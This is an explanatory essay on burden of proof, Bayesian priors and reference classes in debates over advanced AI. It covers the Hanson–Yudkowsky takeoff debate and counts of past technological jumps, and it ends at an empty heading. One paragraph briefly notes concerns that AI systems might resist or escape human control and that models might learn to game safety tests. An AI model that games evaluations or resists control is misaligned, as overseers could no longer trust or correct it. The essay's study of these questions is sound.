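# Claims of Discontinuity and the Burden of Proof in Debates over Advanced AI

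## What a burden of proof is and how precedent and novelty move it

People who argue about advanced AI often appeal to history. Some make an argument from precedent, predicting that AI will follow the pattern of earlier cases that supposedly resemble it, such as electricity or the steam engine. Others make a claim of discontinuity, predicting that some past regularity will not hold for AI. People also use these predictions to settle which side bears the burden of proof, which is the duty to supply enough evidence for a position. If the side that bears the burden fails to meet it, the other side's position stands, so a debater has much less work to do when the burden falls on the opponent.

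Suppose an economist says that big new technologies have always frightened people, that people adapted each time, and that anyone who expects AI to be different should prove it. A programmer answers that nobody has ever built a machine smarter than its makers, and that anyone who wants to build one should first prove it safe. The economist cites precedent and the programmer cites novelty, each as a reason for placing the burden of proof on the other. Both demands could be fair, because the economist wants evidence for a forecast and the programmer wants evidence before an action.

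### Burdens in conversation, in court and in decisions

In conversation, a burden of proof mostly concerns whose turn it is to give reasons. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, distinguish a duty to have evidence from a duty to provide it. Someone who says that dinosaurs are extinct need not produce fossils, while someone who denies it has to explain why. This uneven duty to provide evidence saves time, but the person who believes in the extinction still needs good grounds for the belief, and that duty never shifts to anyone else. So the economist may be entitled to let the programmer give reasons first, but she still needs grounds for thinking that AI resembles the technologies she has in mind.

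*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) explains that courts divide the burden in two. The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence on an issue. It can pass back and forth during a trial, and a party who offers nothing can lose the point before the jury considers it. The burden of persuasion stays with one party throughout. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to convince the jury of guilt, and if the jury is still unsure, the defendant goes free.

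The standard of proof is how sure the jury has to be. Most American civil cases require only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that one side's case is more convincing than the other's. A few require clear and convincing evidence, and criminal cases require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The legal scholar Kaplow, in *Burden of Proof*, treats the choice of standard as a trade-off between two kinds of mistake, because a stricter standard lets off more people who did wrong but penalizes fewer who did not.

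Decisions outside court also involve burdens of proof. Walton and Macagno discuss an example from John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on the law of evidence. A property owner wants an investor to put money into his property, and an opponent wants the investor to refuse. The investor will put money in only if he learns that the property is profitable, so the opponent can win without saying anything. Wigmore called what the owner faces the risk of nonpersuasion. The owner bears this risk because the investor keeps his money when in doubt, not because of anything about the property itself. If the investor had already put his money in and needed a reason to take it out, the same doubt would have favored the owner.

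Arguments about AI rarely have a judge or an agreed procedure, and the participants shift between kinds of burden. "You haven't shown that AI is dangerous" can mean that it is your turn to speak, that your evidence falls short of some standard, or that companies will keep building AI until you provide more.

### Presumption

A presumption is the position that stands until somebody brings enough evidence against it. The classic account is in *Elements of Rhetoric*, a textbook that the English clergyman and logician Richard Whately first published in 1828. Whately called a presumption a "pre-occupation of the ground" and insisted that it does not make a view probable. His main example is the presumption of innocence, which means only that the accusers have to make their case. It does not imply that most people on trial are innocent, or that the court takes the prisoner's innocence for granted,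 since the court would then have to release him at once.

The philosopher Laudan (2013) came to much the same view in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*. Roughly 80% of trials end in conviction, so a juror who began by believing the defendant innocent would usually be wrong. At the outset, the juror can honestly accept only that nobody has shown any proof of guilt.

Whately compared a presumption to a fortress. Troops who could easily hold it may lose if they march out to fight in the open. Similarly, a man who faces a baseless accusation does better to demand proof than to gather scraps of evidence for his innocence, which may look feeble and even raise suspicion. An economist who tries to prove that AI can never cause a disaster also gives up the advantage of the presumption.

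It can be hard to say which side has the presumption in its favor. Whately held that there is a presumption in favor of every existing institution, because change is not good in itself and whoever wants it should justify it, and another against any opinion that contradicts the prevailing one. But he also held that every restriction is an evil in itself, so a reformer who wants to lift one can answer the presumption against change with a presumption against restriction. Presumptions can also switch sides over time. Whately thought the burden of proof lay on Christianity's first preachers, then moved to its critics once the religion was established.

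Whately's principles don't settle whether a law against training larger models or the training itself needs defending. The law is both a change and a restriction, and each counts against it. But training a larger model is also a change, and a far bigger one if the programmer is right about what the model might do.

### Bayes' rule and the size of the burden

In a 2007 article, the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued that scholars of argument had borrowed the burden of proof from law too hastily. A court needs a threshold because it has to reach a verdict. People discussing a question may only want to know how strongly to believe something, and belief can rise or fall without crossing a threshold. Walton and Macagno, whose paper is partly a reply to that article, answer that ordinary arguments also need an agreed point at issue, or nobody could tell which remarks are relevant.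 That seems right, but agreeing on the point at issue gives the discussion a topic without setting a standard of proof.

Hahn and Oaksford's alternative is probability. As Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, describe it, the strength of an argument depends on how far the listener believed the conclusion beforehand and on how much more likely the evidence would be if the conclusion were true. Bayes' rule combines the two. In its odds form it reads:

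posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are those after. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to the claim that AI will make ten years' worth of progress on some test within the next year. The prior odds are 1 to 99. Raising the probability to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11. Reaching 50% requires a ratio of 99, and reaching 90% requires 891. Suppose a laboratory then reports a result that would turn up 55% of the time if the claim were true and 5% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 11, so the forecaster should move from 1% to 10%. A second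 result, equally strong and independent of the first, would bring the combined ratio to 121 and the probability to 55%. If the second result only restates the first, the forecaster should stay at 10%.

Someone who started at 20% would need a likelihood ratio of 4 to reach even odds. So when two people argue about who bears the burden of proof, they may be disagreeing about the prior.

The same arithmetic helps with arguments from missing evidence, which Hahn and Oaksford illustrate with drug tests. "Nobody saw a toxic effect, so the drug is safe" can be a good or poor argument, depending on how well the test detects toxicity. Suppose a test comes out clean for 90% of harmless drugs. If it also detects 90% of toxic ones, a clean result is nine times as probable for a harmless drug as for a toxic one. If it detects only 10% of toxic drugs, a clean result is equally probable for both and is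 no evidence that the drug is safe. Similarly, the strength of the argument "No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so none will" depends on whether the systems built so far could have caused one.

### What makes a claim extraordinary

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in 1979, though the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had written something similar more than a century and a half earlier. Sagan never defined "extraordinary", but Bayes' rule gives the maxim an exact meaning. A claim is more extraordinary the lower its prior odds, and evidence is more extraordinary the higher its likelihood ratio. For the claim to end up more likely than not, the likelihood ratio has to exceed the prior odds against it, so a claim with a prior probability of 1% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 99.

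Evidence has a ratio like that mainly because it would be very improbable if the claim were false. An observation that is certain if the claim is true, but has a 50% chance of occurring if the claim is false, has a ratio of only 2.

People encounter evidence with a likelihood ratio much larger than 99 every day. *Strong evidence is common* gives the example of Mark Xu introducing himself. Before he speaks, the odds that his name is Mark Xu are perhaps one to a million. Afterwards most listeners would bet on it at 20 to 1, which implies a ratio of 20 million. One reader, Marcello Herreshoff, replied that evidence often makes an unlikely idea worth serious consideration but less easily makes it nearly certain. If one person in a thousand carried a perfectly forged driver's license, inspecting a license could not make anyone more than 99.9% sure of the holder's name. This limit matters for forecasts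 about AI because today's observations may look much the same whether a claim is true or false.

The geologist Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, defends a much narrower reading, which he traces to David Hume's essay on miracles. On this view, a claim is extraordinary only if a great many observations contradict exactly that claim. The claim that a stone will hang in the air when released is extraordinary in this sense, but the claim that people can build a heavier-than-air flying machine never was, because the stones people had seen fall had no wings or engines. Deming is right that novelty alone does not make a claim extraordinary, because "nobody has done it" is a much weaker objection than "many people tried and failed". But he also says that earlier failures stop counting as soon as a single condition of the experiment changes. This is too strict,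 because no two cases match in every respect, so we could never learn from past cases. They should instead affect the prior in proportion to how similar they are to the new case.

### Reference classes and three kinds of discontinuity

A forecaster who starts at 1% usually gets that figure from a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new one. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. If 3 technologies out of 300 advanced by ten years' worth of progress in one year, the base rate of such jumps is 1%. Taking the outside view means forecasting from the results of similar cases, while taking the inside view means forecasting from the causes at work in the case itself, such as how fast AI systems could improve their own software. Arguments from precedent rely on the outside view, and people can dispute which cases belong in the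 reference class.

How much a base rate helps depends on the kind of discontinuity being claimed. The claim may be about a jump in a measured trend. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, says that within a year AI went from never winning a Go match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Someone who doubts that such jumps are common can check by counting them.

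A lasting change in the rate of progress is harder to spot, because no single step has to look remarkable. If a quantity that used to double every year begins to double every four months, it grows 512-fold in three years instead of eightfold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes of an "apparent acceleration" in AI progress. The word "apparent" is appropriate because a few fast months could be part of a new trend or a brief spurt in the old one.

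Other people claim that AI will bring a new kind of outcome, such as human extinction. The base rate of human extinction is zero, but someone who believes that only a future, more capable technology could cause it would also expect the rate to be zero so far. Most of the argument therefore has to be about causes.

### Precedent and novelty can each reassure or alarm

Precedent can be grounds for calm about AI, but alarm can rest on precedent as well as novelty. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use precedent to reassure. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, places AI alongside electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being anything like a separate species. Bensinger and colleagues find an alarming precedent in the history of computing. They observe that once people have automated a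 task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better and faster than any human, and they see no reason for AI to stop at the human level.

Novelty can also support opposite positions. A legislator may say that AI is too new to regulate because nobody knows yet what it will do, so any rule written today will probably miss the real problems. A safety researcher may say, for the same reason, that it is too new to release. Bensinger and colleagues are close to the researcher's position, since they expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds AI smarter than humans this decade. The legislator and the researcher could agree completely about how little anyone knows, but the newness of AI doesn't settle their disagreement about what should happen in the meantime.

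### Should people talk about priors instead?

Some writers on AI risk want to drop burdens of proof from the debate. They think a speaker should say "my prior that a pause would help is such and such, and here is why" instead of "the burden is on those who want to pause AI". This proposal has considerable merit. The economist at the start of this section implicitly relied on a reference class, big technologies that people adapted to, without defending it. She also implied that she had no work left to do, which tends to end a conversation. Stating a prior and the reasons for it makes the comparison explicit, so the programmer can challenge it.

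But a prior is only a degree of belief, so the economist and the programmer could agree on a 5% chance of disaster and still disagree about whether to go ahead. Somebody has to decide what happens while the evidence is inconclusive, and how much evidence it would take to change course, which depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be. In court, the burden of proof determines the first and the standard of proof determines the second.

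These were practical questions for AI companies by September 2026. Cotra wrote then that researchers had not agreed on any way to measure how likely more capable AI systems were to resist or escape human control. Companies published scores on tests of their models' behavior, but it was hard to tell whether training had taught the models to game the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that they had slowed some of their training to improve safety, and a number of researchers and industry leaders wanted to slow AI development more generally. Better measurements might eventually show whether that was necessary. Until then, each company had to decide whether to train at full speed or hold back, and it could not settle that decision with a prior alone.

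## Hanson, Yudkowsky and the choice of comparison cases

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for years about how to choose precedents for AI. Both expected machine intelligence to change the world enormously. But Hanson thought that earlier upheavals gave a rough guide to this one, while Yudkowsky thought that nothing in history resembled it closely enough to be a guide.

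### The exchange of 2005

An early exchange took place on a futurists' mailing list. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) cited work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo, who held that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic than the inside view when people apply both with equal skill. Hanson wondered whether futurists overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of checking how long similar ones took.

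Yudkowsky (2005) answered in the same thread that an outside view needs cases almost like repeated rolls of the same die, and that nobody had such data about AI, so there was no outside view of when it would arrive. Hanson had proposed taking all the occasions on which someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was similar to it, and counting how often the event happened. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what this class would show when he chose it. Nobody keeps a list of such predictions, so whoever compiled one would have to decide what belonged on it, and would probably remember the cases that suited the conclusion.

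Hanson replied the same day with another passage from Kahneman and Lovallo, who warned that people "treat significant decision problems as unique" even when they have information about similar ones. He thought the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. This is a good reason to be suspicious when people say their case is special, but it doesn't help to choose between two crude outside views that disagree, which later became the main difficulty.

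### Hanson's growth modes

In June 2008 Hanson proposed his own reference class. *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008) lists four occasions on which a faster kind of growth appeared with little warning: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. The next "singularity" would be a fifth.

The numbers come from Hanson (1998). *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* uses estimates of world product, the total output of the world economy, going back two million years. It describes growth as a series of modes, each with a steady doubling time, whereas other researchers had fitted a single accelerating curve. The largest animal brains had doubled in size every 34 million years. The hunters' economy doubled every 230,000 years, the farmers' every 860, and the industrial economy about every 15.

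The extrapolation assumes that the coming transition will speed up growth about as much as past transitions did. The doubling time fell from 230,000 years under hunting to 860 years under farming, a factor of 267. Dividing today's 15 years by 267 gives a new doubling time of about three weeks. Using the speed-ups from the other two transitions gives five weeks and about three months.

Hanson's own answer was shorter, between one and two weeks or slightly more. He got it by using a different formula to join the modes together. Simply adding them up assumes that the old and new economies grow side by side without affecting each other, and to make that fit the gradual industrial revolution he had to insert an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years. He preferred a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

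C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes, and a higher value of a makes the switch between them more abrupt. When a is 1, the formula is a simple sum, and when a is near 0, the switch is very slow. Hanson's best-fit value of a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. On this fit, the industrial revolution was still going on, and the economy would double every 6.3 years once it finished. Hanson (2000) explained that growth in the middle of such a transition is half as fast as it will be at the end, which is why the doubling time he observed was about 15 years.

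| Transition | Speed-up if industry doubles every 15 years | Next doubling time | Speed-up if industry doubles every 6.3 years | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains to hunting | 148 | 5 weeks | about 155 | 2.1 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 267 | 3 weeks | about 245 | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 57 | 3 months | about 145 | 2.3 weeks |

The change from 15 to 6.3 affects the last row twice, because it gives the next transition a faster starting point and makes the previous speed-up larger. It probably also explains an arithmetic mismatch in Hanson's 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum. In the passage that Econlib (2008) quoted, he says that growth would speed up between 60- and 250-fold, so that an economy doubling every 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. But 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks. Starting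 from six years instead gives roughly the range he states.

So the close agreement in the last column depends heavily on a doubling time that nobody has observed. Both formulas fit the history almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. But using the simple sum and keeping the 58-year mode makes two of the past speed-ups small, and the next doubling time could then be one year or four. Hanson also found that, from data up to 1900, the simple sum would have predicted 35-fold growth over the following century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred formula would have predicted only 22-fold. The first row of the table compares brain size with economic output, so only two speed-ups compare like with like.

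Hanson knew the evidence was thin. In *Testing My Growth Model* he called the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor", and in the abstract of a later version of the paper he wrote only that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. One commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* doubted that people could learn much more from such data with elaborate mathematics than through verbal debate.

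The growth modes at least show that precedent need not favor gradual change. In Hanson's example, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. This is a claim of discontinuity, in the sense of a lasting change in the growth rate, and Hanson based it on the outside view.

### The debate of 2008

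In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length in blog posts that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI rapidly improving itself. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over whether a single AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance of this below 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

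One of Hanson's precedents was Douglas Engelbart, who realized in the early 1960s that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It seemed an ideal start for a small group that wanted to dominate the world by repeatedly improving its tools, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found it flabbergasting that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI, since the mouse did not redesign Engelbart's own mind.

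Hanson also placed the burden of proof on Yudkowsky. Hanson relied on concepts from research on economic growth, which thousands of people had tested over decades, whereas Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had largely worked out for himself. Hanson therefore wrote that "it is up to him to show us" why a single, suddenly superpowerful AI was more likely than it might otherwise seem.

Yudkowsky replied that a trend stops being a guide once its causes change. His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, which human engineers produce. If minds that run a million times faster took over the engineering, progress ought to speed up, however long the old trend had lasted. He called this reasoning the weak inside view, because it supports loose conclusions such as "things should speed up here" but no number. He would use it only for new situations where the causes had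 changed and the arguments strongly favored one side. He thought a detailed inside view works well for a moon rocket, whose parts engineers understand precisely, and he recommended the outside view for ordinary projects that tend to run late.

Yudkowsky's favorite example of a break with the past was the origin of life. For billions of years the universe held only things that formed by accident and lasted a while. Then a molecule that could copy itself appeared, and some of its copies were better at copying. No earlier trend would have led anyone to expect complex organisms such as squirrels. Yudkowsky admitted that he might not have predicted them either without hindsight. The example shows how badly extrapolation can fail, but it is much weaker evidence that reasoning about causes would have succeeded.

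Hanson thought that the contrast between surface resemblance and deep causes was misleading, because the features chosen for a comparison need only bear on the question. A hammer may resemble a mask in color and texture, which helps when decorating a wall but not when packing a toolkit. Yudkowsky agreed that people need such categories but wanted to know where they came from. He said that calling brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" very nearly assumed the conclusion.

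Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes did not continue, and Hanson gave that a probability of a quarter to a half. Such modest confidence in the series makes his position much easier to defend. Yudkowsky's argument about faster engineers supports an acceleration, which Hanson also expected. To conclude that one machine would overtake everybody else, Yudkowsky needed further premises, for example about how quickly competitors could copy an improvement, and it was fair of Hanson to ask for them.

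### Reference class tennis

In January 2010 the blogger taw used the outside view far more aggressively in *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*. taw put belief in a singularity into the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", which supposedly had a 0% success rate. taw invited readers to find a convincing class in which superhuman AI looked likely, and doubted that they could.

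Yudkowsky replied in the comments that taw's skepticism belonged to the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which also had a success rate of zero, and added "PONG". The following month, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". If he had to play, he wrote, he would compare self-improving AI to the beginning of life and to the point at which human design went beyond what evolution could do. He would conclude from these cases that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look "pathetically overconservative".

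The same event therefore had three reference classes. The one taw chose implied that nothing much would happen, Hanson's implied that the whole economy would start doubling every few weeks, and Yudkowsky's implied a break too large to predict from any earlier trend. Yudkowsky observed that whatever happened, people could say afterwards that it had resembled the matching precedent. He preferred not to choose a reference class at all, and to make weak, vague predictions from causes.

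taw's class is the least informative of the three. Even an unbroken record of failure does not make the chance of success zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way of estimating a probability from a short record, gives 1 in 102 after a hundred failures. The class also groups religious prophecies with forecasts that come with a physical mechanism. And it counts beliefs, so the industrial revolution, which did bring something like a new world, is absent unless somebody foresaw it.

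### The homework test

Yudkowsky did accept some outside views. In one study he described, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline and actually finished 1 day before. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it 1 day before the deadline. Their predictions would have been more accurate if they had relied on that experience alone.

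Yudkowsky then asked what makes stopping reasonable. He imagined a forecaster with records of well over a hundred assignments. A new student plans to finish 8 days early, but finished the last three assignments only 1 or 2 days early after making similar plans. The forecaster can confidently predict that the student will finish 1 day early, and can ignore the student's explanation of why this time is different, because the past cases resemble the new one as much as they resemble each other and much the same forces are at work in all of them. Yudkowsky held that an outside view can override other arguments only when the cases are this similar, and he thought the comparison between farming and self-improving AI fell far short of that standard.

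The first half of the test is easier to pass than it looks, because a new case can be very different from the past cases if they are very different from one another. Farming and the growth of animal brains are so different that Hanson could say AI would be no stranger an addition to his list. A pattern that has held through such large changes might hold through another. But Hanson has only three speed-ups, compared with the homework forecaster's more than a hundred cases, and three could be similar by chance.

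The test may also be too strict. Larks, commenting on taw's post, pointed out that people had repeatedly expected shortages of coal, food or oil to stop economic growth. Someone who ignored those details and looked at other 20-year periods since 1800 would have correctly predicted growth of 2 to 3% a year, even though those periods differ far more than homework assignments do. Yudkowsky agreed that these seemed good examples, though perhaps cherry-picked. He responded with nuclear weapons, powered flight and the moon landing, where reasoning from "it has never happened" would have led to a poor forecast.

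In replies below Yudkowsky's post, Hanson denied trying to end the conversation, saying that he had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never rested his case on one projection. He also said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, from outside views that use widely useful categories close to the surface to inside views that use more internal categories and longer chains of inference. He thought the key question was how well grounded the categories were, which matters more in longer chains because errors accumulate. He suggested that each side say what its categories leave out and how well they had worked for other people.

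Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to halt discussion, but insisted that he had done so in his June 2008 post. In it Hanson told readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next singularity as an exception, and suggested that people favor inside views partly to show off. Yudkowsky was right about that passage, because it gives readers a reason to discount any difference between AI and farming before they have heard what the difference is. However, Hanson also asked for "a wary open mind" in the same post, and he was right that he did not otherwise try to halt discussion.

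### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who thought of probabilities as frequencies, discussed it in *The Theory of Probability*. A 50-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs to both the class of smokers and the class of runners, which have different death rates. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That works for the man if there is enough data on smokers who run marathons. The narrowest class for self-improving AI has no past members, and every wider class leaves out something that one side considers essential.

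Some philosophers hoped to avoid the reference class problem by giving up the idea that probabilities are frequencies. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the main rival theories face it as well. He proposed treating conditional probabilities as basic, so that an event's probability is always relative to some description of it. taw, Hanson and Yudkowsky could then each be right about the probability given their own description, but a forecaster would still have to decide which one to act on. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), Roth and Tolbert distinguish estimating one individual probability from making predictions about many individuals. The dispute about AI is of the first kind, so nobody can test a way of choosing classes against many arrivals of AI.

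Bayes' rule partly addresses the problem of choosing comparison cases. In Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, Plato argues that life follows death as waking follows sleep, and another character asks why death isn't more like a candle burning out. In the comments, Peter de Blanc pointed out that a base rate supplies only the prior. A forecaster who stops there can get many different answers by changing which facts define the class and which are left as evidence.

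A forecaster who also uses the remaining facts has less freedom to change the forecast by choosing a different comparison class. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 predictions of a new world came true, and a tested mechanism supported 5 of those 10 and 50 of the 990 failures. Someone who starts with the whole class begins at 1%. The mechanism has a likelihood ratio of 9.9, which raises the probability to 9%. Someone who starts with only the 55 predictions that had a mechanism also gets 9%, since 5 of them came true. Nobody has these counts for AI, so people have to estimate the likelihood ratio by thinking about causes, as Yudkowsky wanted.

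This also suggests a reasonable version of taw's challenge. *In defense of the outside view* says that taw will be convinced if someone shows how the singularity differs from the many failed technological predictions. That puts a burden on believers, but they can meet it with evidence about mechanisms, without finding a reference class in which superhuman AI was already likely.

A more recent post, *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025), applies Yudkowsky's side of the argument to personal ambition. The post argues that people who use AI should stop judging their projects by the success rates of people who worked without it. They can still fail completely, but it claims that the most they could achieve has risen by orders of magnitude. It offers no data for this, and a mathematician replied that AI tools had raised their own productivity by at most 25%. That was one person's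 guess in August 2025, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

The post adds little to the theory, but its subject is much easier to study than a singularity. Many people now start companies and write papers with AI, so researchers can track how these projects turn out and compare them with older projects. The old base rates may be obsolete, as the author says, but the results of these projects will provide new ones.

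## Counting sudden jumps in past technologies

Hanson, Yudkowsky and taw argued about precedents without a count of how often technologies had made sudden jumps. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, tried to provide one in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The group wanted a base rate for abrupt progress, which people could then adjust using evidence about AI itself.

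### How AI Impacts measured a jump

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched for graphs with sudden rises and, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, offered $50 to $500 for a strong example. They then chose what to measure, often based on which data they could find. For a cotton gin, that could be the pounds of cotton a worker cleaned in a day or the cost of cleaning it.

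AI Impacts next had to decide how fast each trend had been moving. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* treats nearly every trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and uses the average rate between an earlier record and the latest one. If progress had clearly sped up, AI Impacts measured from the start of the faster period, but it did not count one isolated leap as a new trend.

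The researchers measured a jump by how many years early it came. In their example, a measure that had been rising by 2 a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the jump is worth 95 years. They called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years and large if it was worth more. They called a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend, since almost any new point can look surprising when the earlier data are sparse or erratic.

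*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 37 trends. Ten events caused large robust jumps and five caused moderate robust ones. Another 48 events put a trend at least ten years ahead of its earlier path, but that path was too unclear for the jump to be remarkable. The ten large jumps came from the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, a German long-range gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

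About 32% of the trends contained at least one large robust jump. On average, each trend had a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year, and these jumps made up 14% of total progress. Grace concluded that they were more common than expected, though still not very common.

### The transatlantic flight and AlexNet

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified bomber at an average of 106 knots. The previous record for crossing the Atlantic was about 26 knots, set by an ocean liner in 1909. AI Impacts calculated that the flight was 351 years ahead of the earlier trend. If that trend was a straight line, this implies that ships had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year. At that rate the extra 80 knots would have taken 361 years, and only ten had passed. The jump would still be large at a somewhat different rate. Record liners went from 18.6 knots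 in 1884 to 26 in 1909, or about 0.3 knots a year, which gives a jump of 260 years.

But planes had become fast gradually. As Grace points out, the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the 1909 liner. For the next sixteen years planes got faster without affecting the transatlantic record, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean. When one finally had the range, the record rose all at once to reflect those years of improvement in speed.

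AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the deep learning boom, did not count as a jump. It entered the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. The lowest error rate had been 28.2% in 2010, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet got 16.4%. At the earlier rate of 2.4 percentage points a year, its 9.4-point improvement would have taken 3.9 years. It took one, which puts AlexNet about 3 years ahead. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also gives figures of 4 years using the logarithm of the error rate and 6 years using its reciprocal. These may be fairer, because going from a 2% error rate to 1% is harder than going from 50% to 49%.

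AI Impacts acknowledges that two years of results are too few to reveal the shape of a trend. No result could have qualified as even a moderate jump on the raw error rate, because at 2.4 points of improvement a year, a program that made no mistakes would have been slightly less than ten years ahead. On the other two scales, an error rate of about 10% or 13% would have qualified.

### Sempere's 50 technologies

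Because AI Impacts went looking for jumps, its count could not show how common they are among technologies in general. Nuño Sempere tried to estimate this in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged for himself whether it had jumped. He thought that 19 had, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the 50 technologies), including those in aviation, printing, radar and transistors. He guessed that a third of these 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large robust jump, which would be 4 of the 50, or 8%.

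Sempere also estimated how long technologies take to jump. Leaving out printing, he measured the wait from 1750, or from the start of the technology if it came later, until the first big jump. The average was 88 years, or roughly a 1% chance per year. Over a decade that becomes:

1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%

This figure applies only to technologies that jump at some point. Multiplying it by the share of technologies that ever jump gives the figure for a technology picked at random, which is 2.3% per decade using Sempere's higher share and 0.8% using his lower one.

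He warned that the chance might not be the same every year, for instance if a new technology always needs some time before it can jump. The 1% is also probably too high, because the average waiting time excludes technologies that have not yet had their first jump, and so leaves out some of the longest waits.

### How the choice of cases affects the count

AI Impacts said that its cases were "heavily skewed" toward large jumps, and offered its 32% only as a loose upper bound for similar trends. In a reply to Sempere, one of its researchers explained that the figure covers technologies that someone had already suggested and that had looked promising after a brief check. Sempere's 24% is closer to the share of all technologies that would meet both conditions.

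The two samples had eight technologies in common, and AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three of them. Leaving out one technology that Sempere had doubts about makes it three out of seven, somewhat more than the one-third he had guessed. He replied that eight cases were too few to worry about the difference. The researcher also suspected that a broad field such as robotics is more likely to contain a jump somewhere than a narrow product such as condoms. Sempere checked his data and found big jumps in 24% of the broad categories and the same share of the narrow ones.

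Sempere's list has its own biases. Wikipedia's editors may have listed whatever came to mind most easily, though they presumably had no interest in jumps. Sempere was interested in jumps and suspected that he saw too many. He suggested averaging several people's judgments, which would be an easy improvement.

Gaps in the records can also look like jumps. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) argues that this is likely in fast-moving fields, and that nobody had demonstrated a statistically reliable jump in performance. AI Impacts had the same worry about two obscure cotton gins from 1747 and 1788, each seemingly more than a thousand years ahead of the trend. But missing data can hardly explain the jump in nuclear weapons, because its researchers checked that no earlier explosive came close.

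In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million records of electronic components from distributors' catalogs instead of starting from a list of suspected jumps. They chose 29 capabilities by hand and looked for spurts, defined as years in which the best products improved by more than about 26%. Of these spurts, 77.8% lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with a spurt, the first year accounted for 79.3% of the improvement on average, though choosing periods that begin with a spurt inevitably raises the first year's share. These results suggest that hardware often improves in steps. But a 26% step is tiny compared with AI Impacts' large jumps, and the study provides little evidence about how common those are.

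### How the choice of measure affects the count

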